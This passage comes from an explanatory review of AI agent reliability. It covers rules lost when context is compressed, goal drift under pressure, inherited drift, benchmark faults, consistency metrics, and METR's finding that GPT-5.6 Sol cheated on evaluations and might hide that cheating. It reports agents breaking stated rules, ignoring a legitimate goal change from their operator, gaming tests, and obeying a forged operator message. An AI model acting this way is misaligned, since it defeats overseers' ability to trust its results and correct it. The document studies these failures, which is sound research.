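| Condition | Average violation rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 47% | 33–63% |
| Rule stated, full history kept | 0% | 0% |
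| Rule stated, history compressed | 30% | 0–59% |

Compression raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms. This makes sense, because training teaches models to protect customers' data but not to follow an organisation's own rules, such as writing every email in English.

A longer input might also have weakened the rule's influence, so Chen tested this separately on GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When the history was replaced with a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because the two summaries differed only in whether they included the rule.

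Chen concludes that the model writing the summary causes the failure, not the model acting on it. The summary writer's effect is well supported, since GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. But the acting model mattered too. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek itself broke the rules in 93% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 33%, with 15 runs for each pairing.

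The main test forced the summaries to be very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, only 23% of summaries kept the rule and the violation rate rose to 28%. But a long run may go through compression many times, and in another test the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

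Violations also depended on the compression method and the rule's position. Dropping the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, while a method that always kept the first message led to none. Rules kept their full effect in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses don't compress, but lost much of it in an ordinary user message or a memory entry.

DeepSeek broke rules in 59% of runs after compression, compared with 37% when nobody had stated the rules, and Chen suggests that compressing a rule can be worse than never giving it. But the difference is only six runs out of 27, and on average the seven models broke rules less often after compression than when nobody had stated them.

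### Drift, forgetting, error and new instructions

The agent that paid the deposit had lost a rule but kept its aim. In goal drift, an agent gradually departs from a goal that is still in its input. It helps to distinguish four cases because their remedies differ.

| Case | What the booking agent does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Pays a deposit after the summary drops the rule | The rule is missing from the input, and restoring it corrects the behaviour |
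| Error | Enters 13 March on the form | The agent's other actions and its stated goal still fit 12 March |
| Drift | Starts looking for the grandest room after reading many hotels' sales emails | The goal is in the input, but the actions increasingly serve another one |
| Legitimate change | Books a room for £2,300 after the manager raises the limit to £2,500 | A person with authority changed the goal |

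The agent's actions alone rarely show which case it is, so someone also has to check what the model's input contained at the time and who wrote it. In the last case, an agent that kept to the £2,000 limit would be at fault.

### Agents under competing pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift in agents that managed an investment portfolio for a fictional firm. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They chose the stocks so that each served only one of these aims.

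In one experiment, the agents traded for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails argued for the other aim. For example, an email might explain that a pension fund needed higher returns. No message directly told the agent to change its goal. In another, the system prompt itself told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions.

To score drift through action, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that went into the right stocks in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the score is

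$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it has a drift score of 0.2. Subtracting the baseline removes some ordinary error, because the 20% that the agent misplaces even without pressure doesn't count as drift. A second score measured drift through inaction, which meant failing to sell the wrong stocks after the temporary aim had ended. At the end of these runs, the researchers also asked each agent to state its goal.

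All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the worst scores with the profit goal. Telling the agent in the prompt that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other reduced drift substantially in every case.

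Even with that stronger prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit as a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks after the longest temporary phases. The agents' statements matched their trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs, which suggests that its poor results were not just trading mistakes.

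Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone explains little of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. The models seem to have copied the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

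### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025 and a more explicit prompt. Under pressure alone, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

The results changed when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason before acting continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. This fits the idea that models copy the behaviour in their input. The finding matters wherever a harness starts a job with a cheap model and passes the whole record to a better one. But the effect depends on the task. In a simpler simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency-room queue, nearly all the models recovered.

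Some of what the researchers count as drift may be error. In the hardest takeover, which followed a temporary phase of 32 quarters, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues call this drift because the prompt told the agents to use the entire budget. But an agent that names the right goal and buys accordingly may just as well have failed to carry out the goal in full. The prompt's wording can produce the same result. In another takeover test, GPT-5 mini drifted when the prompt didn't mention existing holdings, but not when it did.

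The researchers also tested a legitimate change of goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent that keeps its goal under pressure is therefore not always following its instructions. It may resist a hostile email only because it is repeating what it did last quarter, and the same habit makes it ignore a new goal from its operator.

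Coding agents drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a standing instruction and 12 programming requests, with comments in the code that opposed the instruction. One instruction told the agents to skip a repeated security check to save time. With comments urging more security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100% by time step 9 of 12. When the instruction required the check and the comments urged speed, the model drifted little. Training appears to have given it a preference for security, which made comments urging security more effective. Grok Code Fast 1's drift was less reassuring, as it stopped anonymising personal data in response to comments that the full data was more useful.

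The researchers tried to separate drift from error by measuring violations in two ways. A program searched the code for them, and a second model looked for signs that the agent had broken the instruction on purpose. When the instruction was to write passwords directly into the code and no comments argued against it, the program found more violations as the run went on, but the second model found no deliberate ones, so these were probably mistakes.

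Drift is harder to distinguish from a change of instruction here. One comment was a privacy notice that cited a warning from the legal department and banned the instructed behaviour with immediate effect. A human programmer who found it would probably stop and ask. The agents could not check who had written it, and those that complied may have taken it for a new instruction.

### Separating goal-directedness from ability

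A poor result can also mean that the agent isn't able to do the task, however closely it keeps to the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward its given goal. They compare three average results on the same task:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

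$R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices would achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

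To predict $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers first give the model the subtask of estimating one block's height and record its errors. They then simulate the full task 10,000 times, each time adding a recorded error to each block's true height, picking the two blocks that now look tallest, and recording the true height of the tower those two blocks make.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so random choices average 16. From one model's errors on the subtask, the simulation predicts that it should build the 18 cm tower 90% of the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 17.8. In the full task it builds the three towers, from tallest to shortest, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and averages 17.0. Its score is

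$$GD = \frac{17.0 - 16}{17.8 - 16} \approx 0.56$$

A second model measures less accurately, so the simulation predicts an average tower height of only 17.0. If the model reaches that average, it scores 1 because it has used all of its ability. The first model builds equally tall towers without using all of its ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this task and on three others that involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Longer inputs did not explain the decline.

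The models were scored on how well they did relative to their abilities, with 1 meaning they did as well as their abilities allowed. Their ranking was similar across the tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top. When the models had to carry out a plan despite random disturbances, none did so perfectly, but these two still scored close to 1. GPT-4o scored lower because it carried out given plans almost flawlessly when that was all it had to do, but was no better than the others at the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little.

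The method assumes that the task splits into subtasks and that the model can see how they fit together. Otherwise, a lack of planning ability will look like a lack of effort. A model that also makes little effort on the subtasks will seem less able than it is, which raises its score. The researchers excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, some of which may have shown low goal-directedness. A model may also take few measurements because its developers trained it to be brief. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because all the tests used toy blocks and models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies.

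### Comparing behaviour with internal representations

Even a model that uses its abilities fully may choose badly because it has a wrong picture of its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for its picture of the situation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, find its way to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, which it could see in full as text.

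The model's behaviour mostly looked goal-directed. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. It also fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activations to predict what is on each square. Its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but predicted the walls poorly.

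This gave them a second map for judging each move. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. These moves may therefore reflect an imprecise picture of the grid more than a failure to pursue the goal. But some would match by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. The decoded map also matched fewer of the model's moves overall than the true map did (82.5% compared with about 87%). When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded map matched more moves than the true map, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

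Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning, but even then it got only 7% of five-move sequences right.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activations to see whether the moves would change. Altering one network layer at a time had no effect; only altering all layers at once did. It remains unclear whether the decoded maps guide the model's choices, and the study covers only one model.

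### Whether agents have goals

On one view, the booking agent has the goal of finding a room if assuming that it does helps to predict, understand or control its behavior. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in using this as a minimal sense of goal-directedness. The system must also aim for some state in many different situations and try to maintain it when something interferes. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but tables and pocket calculators don't. The minimal sense explains how the manager, without knowing anything about neural networks, can expect the agent to try another venue after a refusal. This sense is also enough for the drift experiments, and Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claims about internal states.

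But several goals can fit the same behaviour. If every free room so far has cost less than £2,000, "find a room within the limit" and "find any room" predict the same actions. Dung also describes a more demanding sense of goal-directedness, in which a system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly. Its opposite is habit, where a system repeats actions that have worked before. An agent that copies its own past trades seems closer to acting from habit, even if it is goal-directed in the minimal sense.

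Arghal and colleagues argue that attributing goals requires internal evidence as well as behaviour. This accounts for cases where the same behaviour has different causes. An agent may make a wrong move because its map is wrong, or behave well during a test because doing so serves some other aim. If internal evidence were strictly required, though, hardly anyone could yet attribute a goal to an agent, because the methods are new and what they find hasn't been shown to cause behaviour.

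Perrier and Bennett argue that language-model agents are too unstable to be treated as normal agents with lasting goals. The model keeps no state, can answer the same input differently each time, reacts to small changes of wording, and interacts with the world only through text. Unlike a person, who stays the same person however others describe them, the agent has aims that depend on which text the harness selects. This explains lost rules and inherited drift well, where a different history changed what the same model pursued.

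The argument is weaker when applied to all such agents. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal even with a misleading history, and most of the models from 2025 kept to theirs for 30 simulated quarters under pressure. The agent also includes the harness, which does keep state. Perrier and Bennett reply that stored text still has to pass through an unpredictable model, but they accept that how much this matters is an empirical question and want developers to measure it. The minimal sense is enough for predicting a run, provided that people attribute the goal to the whole system and only under conditions similar to those it was tested in.

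### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest way to avoid losing rules is to keep them out of the summary. In a method Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after each compression. This reduced violations from 30% to zero across the seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Pinning 15 unrelated rules alongside the relevant one caused no violations.

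Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated, so a limit the manager merely implied would still get lost. It also makes legitimate changes harder to handle. When a recent message falsely attributed to the operator cancelled the pinned rule, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as something no message could override reduced this to 10%. A model can't reliably tell a real update from a fake one when both arrive as text, so real updates need a separate channel that the harness can verify.

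Another weakness is that a distant goal gives little guidance about the next action. Restating the current subgoal addresses this. In *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a model first divides the task into four subgoals. Before each action, the agent names its current subgoal and writes a sentence about its progress. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 50.7% with this method and in 35.8% when it reflected on the final goal instead. On a set of simulated science experiments, success rose from 25.6% to 33.6%. The model also attempted fewer impossible actions.

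Jung and Jung measured task success, not drift, and used older models. The smallest model gained the most, so current models may benefit less. A poor plan could also make the results worse. A subgoal can become a distraction, as the temporary profit aim did in the trading experiments. Jung and Jung therefore keep the full task instruction in the system prompt throughout the run. The booking agent could likewise work on "get quotes from three venues" while every input still includes the date, the £2,000 limit and the ban on deposits.

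## Measuring whether an agent succeeds

A developer who pins the booking agent's rules or restates its subgoals needs to measure whether this helps. Measuring a single-turn system can be simple. If the question is a sum, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. A booking has no single correct answer, because a hotel, a university room and a community hall may all meet the specification, and the agent can find each of them by several routes. The booking can also look fine even though the agent sent the attendees' home addresses to ten hotels on the way. The same agent may also succeed one day and fail the next with the same instruction, because a small difference in its first email changes the replies it gets and everything it does afterwards.

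### Setting up a test

Someone who wants to test the booking agent has to make the following choices, roughly in this order.

| Choice | For the booking agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A four-part specification and a starting state in which at least one room qualifies | No room qualifies, so even a perfect agent fails |
| Environment | Simulated venues and an email server that the evaluator can reset | The venues answer more promptly and clearly than real ones |
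| Harness | The same tools, step limit and instructions for every model | The harness suits one model better than another |
| Test of success | A program that checks the venues' records against the specification | The program rejects a suitable room or accepts an unsuitable one |
| Number of runs | 50 tasks with five runs each | One lucky run passes for reliability |
| Cost | Money and time per successful booking | An agent looks better only because it spent more |
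| Trajectories | People or an AI judge read some of the runs, including successful ones | Nobody notices that the agent broke a rule |

The evaluator needs a simulation because every run has to start from the same state, and a real hotel won't accept and cancel the same booking 250 times.

Taking cost into account can reverse a ranking of agents by success rate. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of runs at £6 each and another in 80% of runs at £1 each. If the office can recognise a failure and try again, a successful booking costs £6.67 on average with the first agent and £1.25 with the second. If nobody notices a failed booking until 40 people arrive and can't get in, the first agent is probably the better choice.

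### Scoring the result and the route

The usual test of success checks only the final state, which the agent can reach by any route. A program can easily apply this test to thousands of runs. But Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If a booking fails after sixty emails, the result doesn't show whether the agent went wrong in the second email or the fifty-ninth.

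Evaluators can also check the trajectory. A program can check some rules at every step, such as a £2,000 limit on the agent's total commitments. Other rules need a person or an AI judge to read the run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used an AI judge on tau-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests such as refunds and changes to flight bookings. The judge looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

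The researchers gave each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, counted the worst one in each run, and combined frequency and severity in one score:

$$\text{Safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, an agent that exposes a customer's data in one run out of 100 gets 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a minor slip in four runs out of 100. Most companies would prefer the second agent, so the score should be reported with a count of severe violations, which Rabanser and colleagues also provide. Similarly, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare disaster.

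An AI judge makes its own errors, some of which may be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step scores that developers use to train agents and evaluators use to test them may rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like. If both sets of scores reward activity rather than progress, training will produce busier agents and their test scores will rise.

### Average success and repeated success

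Two very different agents can both average an 80% success rate. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently in each run. The other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Average success | At least one of five runs succeeds | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Four tasks in five always succeed, one never does | 80% | 80% | 80% |

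The figures in the first row are $1 - 0.2^5$ and $0.8^5$. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. The 2024 paper that introduced tau-bench also introduced pass^k.

Pass@k suits work where someone can compare several attempts and discard the bad ones before they do harm, such as five drafts of an enquiry email, while pass^k suits work where each attempt takes effect at once. An office that lets an agent pay for rooms unsupervised needs every payment to be right, because earlier successes don't recover the money spent on a wrong booking.

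The two agents also need different fixes. For the first, a developer might add a check before payment, because that agent can do every task but sometimes makes mistakes. A check won't help with the task that the second agent always fails. That agent may need a better model or a missing tool, or the test may be faulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them in all runs, some runs or none. It also compares the number of successes on each task between two versions of an agent, so an improvement from one success in three to two in three counts even though the agent still can't do the task reliably.

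If an agent succeeds in $C$ of $N$ runs on a task, evaluators can estimate both measures by imagining every possible set of $k$ runs drawn from the $N$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the first of these formulas, and the second follows the same logic:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

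Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and $k = 5$. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of these sets contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^5 is 22%. Every set contains at least one success, so the estimate for pass@5 is 100%. A simpler method for pass^5 raises the observed success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33%. This method overestimates on average, because a lucky batch of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it.

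A large gap between pass@k and pass^k means that the agent can succeed but doesn't do so consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k describes only the current model and neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after training. The gap therefore doesn't show that more reinforcement learning will help, though developers sometimes take it as a reason to do more.

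### How consistent current agents are

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times per model. Several models solved most of the tasks at least once but solved few of them reliably.

| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
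| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for 20 successes, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second at 46.9%, although it ranked only fifth by average success rate, at 58.3%. So at least about four-fifths of Astra's successes must have come from tasks it solves almost every time, making it more like the second agent in the example than the first. A company choosing by average success would have picked a less dependable model.

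The last column uses the simpler method, so it is somewhat too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, which is 8.7% of all tasks, compared with the 11.8% in the table. The difference comes from tasks with one or two failures. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds nothing to the 8.7%, but the simpler method counts it as $0.95^{20}$, or 36% of a task.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts at each task. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. The paper attributes this to failures that recur from one attempt to the next, so retrying would not have solved the problem.

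Rabanser and colleagues looked at consistency more broadly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 tasks from tau-bench. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the agent's consistency score for that task is

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on the task, and close to 0 if its runs split almost evenly. The researchers average this score over all the tasks. With enough runs, the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score 0.36, and the one that always fails a fifth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest would score 1.

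Consistency was low for all the models. Where possible, the researchers switched off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output, so much of the variation must have come from elsewhere, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's computers are. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on the research questions.

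Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that always fails, and smaller models fail more tasks.

The researchers also varied the test conditions. When tools returned errors or a database changed its date format, most models did nearly as well as before. But rewording the instruction without changing its meaning affected many of them. For the booking agent, this would mean different chances of success with "book a room for 40" and "reserve a space for 40 people".

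An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can flag the bookings that probably failed, because the manager can then check only those. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate than older models' was. On GAIA, however, newer models are no better at giving successful runs higher confidence than failed ones. For example, if an agent succeeds on 80% of bookings and reports 80% confidence after every one, its confidence is right on average, but the manager can't use it to decide which bookings to check.

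Overall reliability improved only slightly over the study's 24 months, and more on tau-bench than on GAIA. The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers weighted the measures, and they used one harness for each benchmark. The finding of low consistency is better supported, because *One Success Isn't Reliability* used other tasks and four times as many runs and also found low consistency in most of the models reported here.

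### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 250 runs. With the agent that has an 80% chance on every task, 50 tasks with five runs each give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

For the agent that always fails some tasks, the four repeats add nothing. The only uncertainty is whether the 50 tasks contain more or fewer of the impossible ones than they should, so the standard error is

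$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Adding tasks is the best way to improve an estimate of average success, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs of each task. Treating every run as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2's average of 46.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points on either side, which accounts for differences between tasks. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would shrink that margin to 1 point.

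### When the test is wrong

An agent may fail a task every time because the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. They left those tasks out of their main results. Agents were much more accurate on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that was confident in a correct solution no longer lost marks for disagreeing with a faulty key.

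An agent can also pass some tests by doing nothing. The right response to some tau-bench requests is to refuse, which leaves the airline's database unchanged, as would an agent that never acts. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Their checklist for people who build agent tests separates two requirements: an agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the scoring program should recognise success correctly. A simple precaution is to run a do-nothing agent and a random one before testing real agents, because the test needs repair if either scores well.

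SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives them real problems to fix in open-source software and scores each fix by running tests. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a substantial share of the reported successes reflect weak tests or solutions that the model saw in training. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version that people had already checked. At least 59.4% of these problems, or 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

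Of these faults, weak tests and leaked solutions inflate an agent's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, and their balance differs between models, because a model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a test that a correct original solution fails. As agents improve, faulty problems will make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a rise from 85% to 90% may reflect memorised answers more than better programming.

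### Cheating on an evaluation

Even a sound task gives a misleading result if the agent passes without doing the work. Such cheating is a form of specification gaming, and METR defines it as exploiting faults in the evaluation environment, or using methods the task forbids, to score better.

In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

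| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting these runs as failures makes sense for someone who wants useful work, since a manager whose agent fakes a booking confirmation still has no room. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the runs as successes assumes that it could have done so every time. Leaving them out is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to a task's difficulty. In this case, leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have helped METR most in estimating the model's limit, which explains the enormous interval.

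METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from outside METR's own measurement. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's text because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

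METR adds that the wording of the task and the instructions in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. If a later model had a lower measured rate, it might be cheating less or hiding it better. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model is hiding its cheating.

### Asking experts to judge the work

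All these tests rely on a program to check whether the agent succeeded. Tasks that a program can check are also easier to train agents on, so a test made up of them may favour what agents do best. Newsroom America, citing METR's November update, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends on judgment.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on two AI papers that had not yet been published. The team asked the researchers who wrote each paper to write down its main research question. An agent then received each question, thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing, and six days to write its own paper. It could not look up the answer or remember it from training, because the original papers were not public. The original researchers, who had spent months on the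 same question, then reviewed the agent's paper.

The authors clearly rejected both papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. To find out why, the researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the records of the runs. The agents had proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also broke explicit rules on paper length and on how much time to spend exploring.

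During the runs, the agents consulted AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of running better experiments. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 70% of the time would still have a 9% chance of failing twice in a row. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers, who are publicly sceptical of claims about rapidly self-improving AI, acknowledge both problems and recruited collaborators with other views. Some of these collaborators disagreed about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they got stuck on their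 early ideas. The records are stronger evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because whether an agent left its budget unspent or broke a page limit doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has measured success on tasks its researchers give agents in their daily work. This avoids artificial tasks, but all the figures are self-reported and nobody designed the tasks for measurement.

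The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once, so the agent and the person shared the success.

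In November a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gave figures for tasks that agents completed without human help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* relays these results:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

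Success rates varied widely by type of task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required code to run finished models. TechRadar also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents.

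OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose an agent always completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 5% to 43%, its overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%. The figures could also understate the agents' progress. The September report found that researchers were delegating more complex work over time, which may have made the tasks within each time band harder. Repeating a fixed set of tasks each month would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks they are given.

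The scoring adds more uncertainty. The September report left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also be wrong. If it misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 10% would appear as 18%, while a true rate of 50% would still appear as 50%. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier may miss these.

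Naam used the November data and similar figures from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below the hours extrapolated from METR's tests. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap exists because METR's human times come from people new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. He estimates the whole gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, so expertise can't explain all of it. The rest could come from messier tasks, the adjustments, or the extrapolations, which rely on general test scores for models whose time horizon METR hasn't measured.

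### Separating the model from the harness

Every result in this section belongs to a model in a particular harness. To separate the two, evaluators can run several models in several harnesses and compare all the combinations. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
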